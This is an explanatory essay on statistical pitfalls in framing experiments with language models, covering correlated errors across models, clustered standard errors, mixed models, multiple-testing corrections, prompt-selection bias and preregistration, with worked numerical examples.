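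Different models can often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of models on one leaderboard chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Errors were more similar between models from the same company or with the same architecture, but also between highly accurate models from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the formula for effective sample size, the three models are equivalent to 1.2 independent models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the average correlation between 15 models was 0.83, or 0.60 to 0.69 by measures less sensitive to extreme questions, which makes them equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.6 independent models. Models from the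 same family were not distinguishably more alike than others in that study, so choosing one model per developer may not make the observations independent.

These figures probably overstate the problem for framing experiments. They describe errors in answers, but a framing experiment compares each model with itself, which cancels much of what its two answers share. The relevant correlation is between the models' departures from the average prompt effect, and none of these three studies measured it. If it were 0.2, eight models would count as 3.3 independent models, and if it were 0.5, they would count as 1.8.

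Results from Wang and Zhang's voting dilemma suggest that responses from models in the same family can be highly correlated. All three Mistral models switched completely from one option to the other, so the second and third added little evidence beyond the first.

The discount for shared training also depends on how broad the claim is. A study of how current commercial models respond can treat that training as part of its subject. But if the claim extends to models that developers might train differently, the study provides only one example of the shared training, however many models it includes.

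### A medium effect from eight models

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* reports that the contemplative prompt raised eight models' belief that the world is safe by a Hedges' g of 0.58. Whether that is distinguishable from no effect depends on how g was calculated. The preprint gives no formula, but captions to related figures describe g as calculated on each model's shift from its own answers without a prompt. If so, g is probably the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the eight shifts, with a correction for small samples.

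Undoing the correction and multiplying by the square root of the number of models gives the t statistic, the average shift in standard errors:

d = 0.58 / [1 − 3/(4 × 7 − 1)] = 0.65

t = 0.65 × √8 = 1.85

With eight shifts, there are seven degrees of freedom and p is about 0.11. The 95% interval for the average shift runs from −0.18 to 1.49 standard deviations of the shifts, so the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a very large one. For the belief that the world is alive, the g of 0.63 gives a p of about 0.09.

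This conclusion could change if the researchers divided by the spread of the models' scores instead. The p-value would then depend on the correlation between each model's two scores. With a correlation of 0.8, the same 0.58 would give p ≈ 0.03. Publishing the eight shifts as numbers would settle the question.

In these figures, one star marks a g of at least 0.50 and two mark at least 0.80, whereas stars in other figures of the same preprint mark significance. On the natural reading of how g was calculated, eight models need a g of about 0.74 to reach p < 0.05, so a result with one star may not be significant. All these p-values also assume that the models are independent, and these eight are not.

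### Cluster-robust errors, resampling and mixed models

A cluster is a group of related observations, such as all the replies to one task. The simplest method is to average each cluster and analyse the averages. Three other methods can handle unequal clusters and more complicated designs.

Cluster-robust standard errors add up the deviations from the overall average within each cluster before squaring them:

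SE = (1/n) √[Σ_c (Σ_i (s_ic − s̄))²]

Here s_ic is the score of reply i in cluster c, s̄ is the overall average and n is the number of replies. Suppose a model answers ten tasks five times each and gives harmful replies every time on three tasks and never on the other seven. The rate of harmful replies is 30%, and treating the 50 replies as independent gives a standard error of 6.5 points. In the clustered formula, the five deviations for each task have the same sign and add up, so the standard error is 14.5 points, the same as for ten independent replies. To compare two prompts, Miller applies the formula to the difference between them on each question. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library for this kind of paired and clustered comparison.

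The method needs many clusters because it estimates the variation between clusters from the clusters themselves, and with few clusters that estimate tends to be too low. *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum and warns that panels of 11 to 20 models produce 8% to 12% false positives in tests that should produce 5%. In the simplest case, with equal clusters and normally distributed cluster averages, the uncorrected formula gives about 11% false positives with eight models and 25% with three.

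The cluster bootstrap repeatedly draws whole clusters at random, with replacement, taking as many as the original study had. It recalculates the effect for each sample and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. It works well for awkward measures such as d′ if there are plenty of tasks to draw from. With three models, however, only ten different samples are possible. If all three models improved, every sample will show an improvement, so the interval will exclude zero even though the sign test gives p = 0.25. The Worldviews study calculates the intervals for its correlations between belief and safety by resampling models, of which it has at most eight.

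A mixed model is a regression that estimates several sources of variation at once. For harmful replies, it might be

log odds of harm = β₀ + β₁ × prompt + a_task + b_model + c_model × prompt

The prompt variable is 1 for the framing prompt and 0 for the control, so β₁ is the average effect. The a and b terms let some tasks and some models produce more harm than others. The last term, prompt-by-model, lets the prompt work better on some models than on others. A similar term for tasks is usually needed.

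Leaving out the prompt-by-model term means assuming that the prompt affects every model equally. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 10 points across models, and a study tests three models on 1,000 tasks each. The standard error of the average effect for models in general is at least 10/√3, or about 5.8 points, but an analysis without the term might report about 1 point.

Including a term for variation across models doesn't guarantee a reliable result when there are few models. If the true effects vary across models as much as the sampling noise, the regression will estimate that variation as zero 39% of the time with three models and about one time in six with eight. It then gives the same result as a regression without the term.

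Burnat and Davidson's pilot shows how the statistical method can make a small study look precise. They fitted a mixed model to test whether instruction training changed the effect of the evaluation frame on refusals, and estimated the change at 0.67 on the log-odds scale, with an interval from 0.39 to 0.94. This interval was narrower than the cluster-robust one, which they attribute partly to the mixed model's stronger assumptions and partly to an approximation that understates uncertainty in small samples. The model also let the refusal rate vary across the 20 requests but not the effect of the frame, which could have narrowed the interval further.

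They faced the same problem when they repeated an analysis on the seven requests with the closest paraphrases. They judged seven too few for a test by request, so they tested 98 matched sets of replies to those requests instead and obtained p = 0.001. A test by request could not have given a p-value below 0.016, even if all seven requests had moved the same way.

For studies with few clusters, Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends using bias-corrected methods or sensitivity analyses instead of conventional cluster-robust standard errors, and reporting the number of clusters and the correlation within them. Most framing experiments have many tasks and few models, so researchers can cluster by task, report each model separately, and make no numerical claims about models they didn't test.

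### Many tests at once

Testing each model separately also increases the chance of a false positive. If a prompt has no effect and a researcher tests it on 24 models at the 5% level, an average of 1.2 tests will be significant by chance. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is 71%.

The relational-ethics experiment found eight significant reductions, whereas chance alone would produce about 0.6. However, the tests use the same scenarios and LLM judge, so a quirk in either could produce several false positives at once.

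Holm's correction limits the chance of any false positive in a set of tests to 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. At the first failure, the procedure stops and every remaining result counts as non-significant. Suppose a study of the safety monitor has five outcomes:

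| Outcome | p | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 0.004 | 0.05/5 = 0.010 | Significant |
| Over-refusal | 0.011 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | Significant |
| Raters' preference | 0.020 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | Not significant, stop |
| Accuracy | 0.024 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | Not significant |
| Clarity | 0.210 | 0.05/1 = 0.050 | Not significant |

The effect on accuracy does not count as significant, even though its p-value is below its own threshold, because the procedure had already stopped. Without a correction, the researcher would have reported four significant effects.

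The correction covers only the tests that the researcher includes in it. For the identity prompts, the Worldviews study corrects over 16 comparisons, which matches four prompts times four belief scales for a single model. Each model then has up to a 5% chance of at least one false positive, so across eight models the chance could be as high as 34%. Correcting within each model is acceptable for a claim about one particular model, but not for picking out whichever model reacted.

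Correcting for multiple tests also doesn't fix a wrong unit of analysis. The same study tested whether beliefs shifted after two copies of a model had talked to each other. Six models held five dialogues each, and the significance tests treated each dialogue as a unit, although the methods section lists the model as the unit. With six models as the units, the smallest possible p-value in such a test is 0.031, and Holm's correction over the four scales would raise it to 0.125. The published significance stars can support a claim about those six models, but not about models in general.

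### Choosing the best of several prompts

Researchers often try several prompts and report the one that worked best. Its score is likely to be too good, because the best-scoring prompt usually comes out ahead partly by chance. Suppose ten prompts all produce harmful replies at a true rate of 35%, and each is tested on a separate set of 100 tasks. The standard error of each measured rate is 4.8 points, and the lowest of the ten will on average be about 1.54 standard errors below the true rate. The best-scoring prompt will therefore appear to produce about 28% harmful replies, 7 points below its true rate. With 20 prompts, the difference would be about 9 points.

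Running all ten prompts on the same tasks reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the results of any two prompts on a given task correlate at 0.5, the false improvement shrinks to about 5 points.

Highlighting the most responsive model has the same effect. With 76 scenarios and a standard error of about 7.5 points per model, noise alone would make the largest fall among 24 models about 15 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall of roughly 40 points in the relational-ethics experiment is too large to be due to chance alone, and it would easily remain significant after Holm's correction. But a repeat of the experiment would probably find a smaller fall.

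Held-out tasks, which play no part in choosing the prompt, give an unbiased estimate of its effect. Lin recommends refining a prompt on one set of examples and testing the final version on another. For the ten prompts, the researcher could use 100 tasks to pick a winner, then compare only the winner and the control on 100 new tasks. New replies to the original tasks, or to paraphrases of them, would not be enough, because the winner may suit those particular tasks. If the claim extends to other models, the researcher also needs to hold out some models.

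Once the researcher adjusts the prompt after seeing the held-out result, the held-out tasks become part of the selection. The temptation to do this is strong because another attempt takes so little effort. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that researchers can quickly test many prompt variations, parameter settings and ways of extracting answers, whereas the cost of recruiting people limits such exploration in human studies. A reader who sees one prompt and one p-value can't tell whether the researcher tried 30 other prompts.

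Preregistration, a dated public plan written before the data exist, makes those choices visible. The plan for a framing experiment should specify the main outcome, the exclusions and the treatment of ties. It should also list every wording, model and task set, name the unit of analysis, and specify how the analysis will handle clusters and multiple tests. Lin also asks for a stopping rule, which prevents a researcher from adding tasks until p falls below 0.05. The paper can still include exploratory analyses if they are labeled as exploratory.

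A preregistered plan is easier to evade in a study of language models than in a study of people, because a researcher can privately run the whole experiment in an afternoon and then register the version that worked. It would mostly prevent this if a colleague wrote the held-out tasks and released them only after registration.
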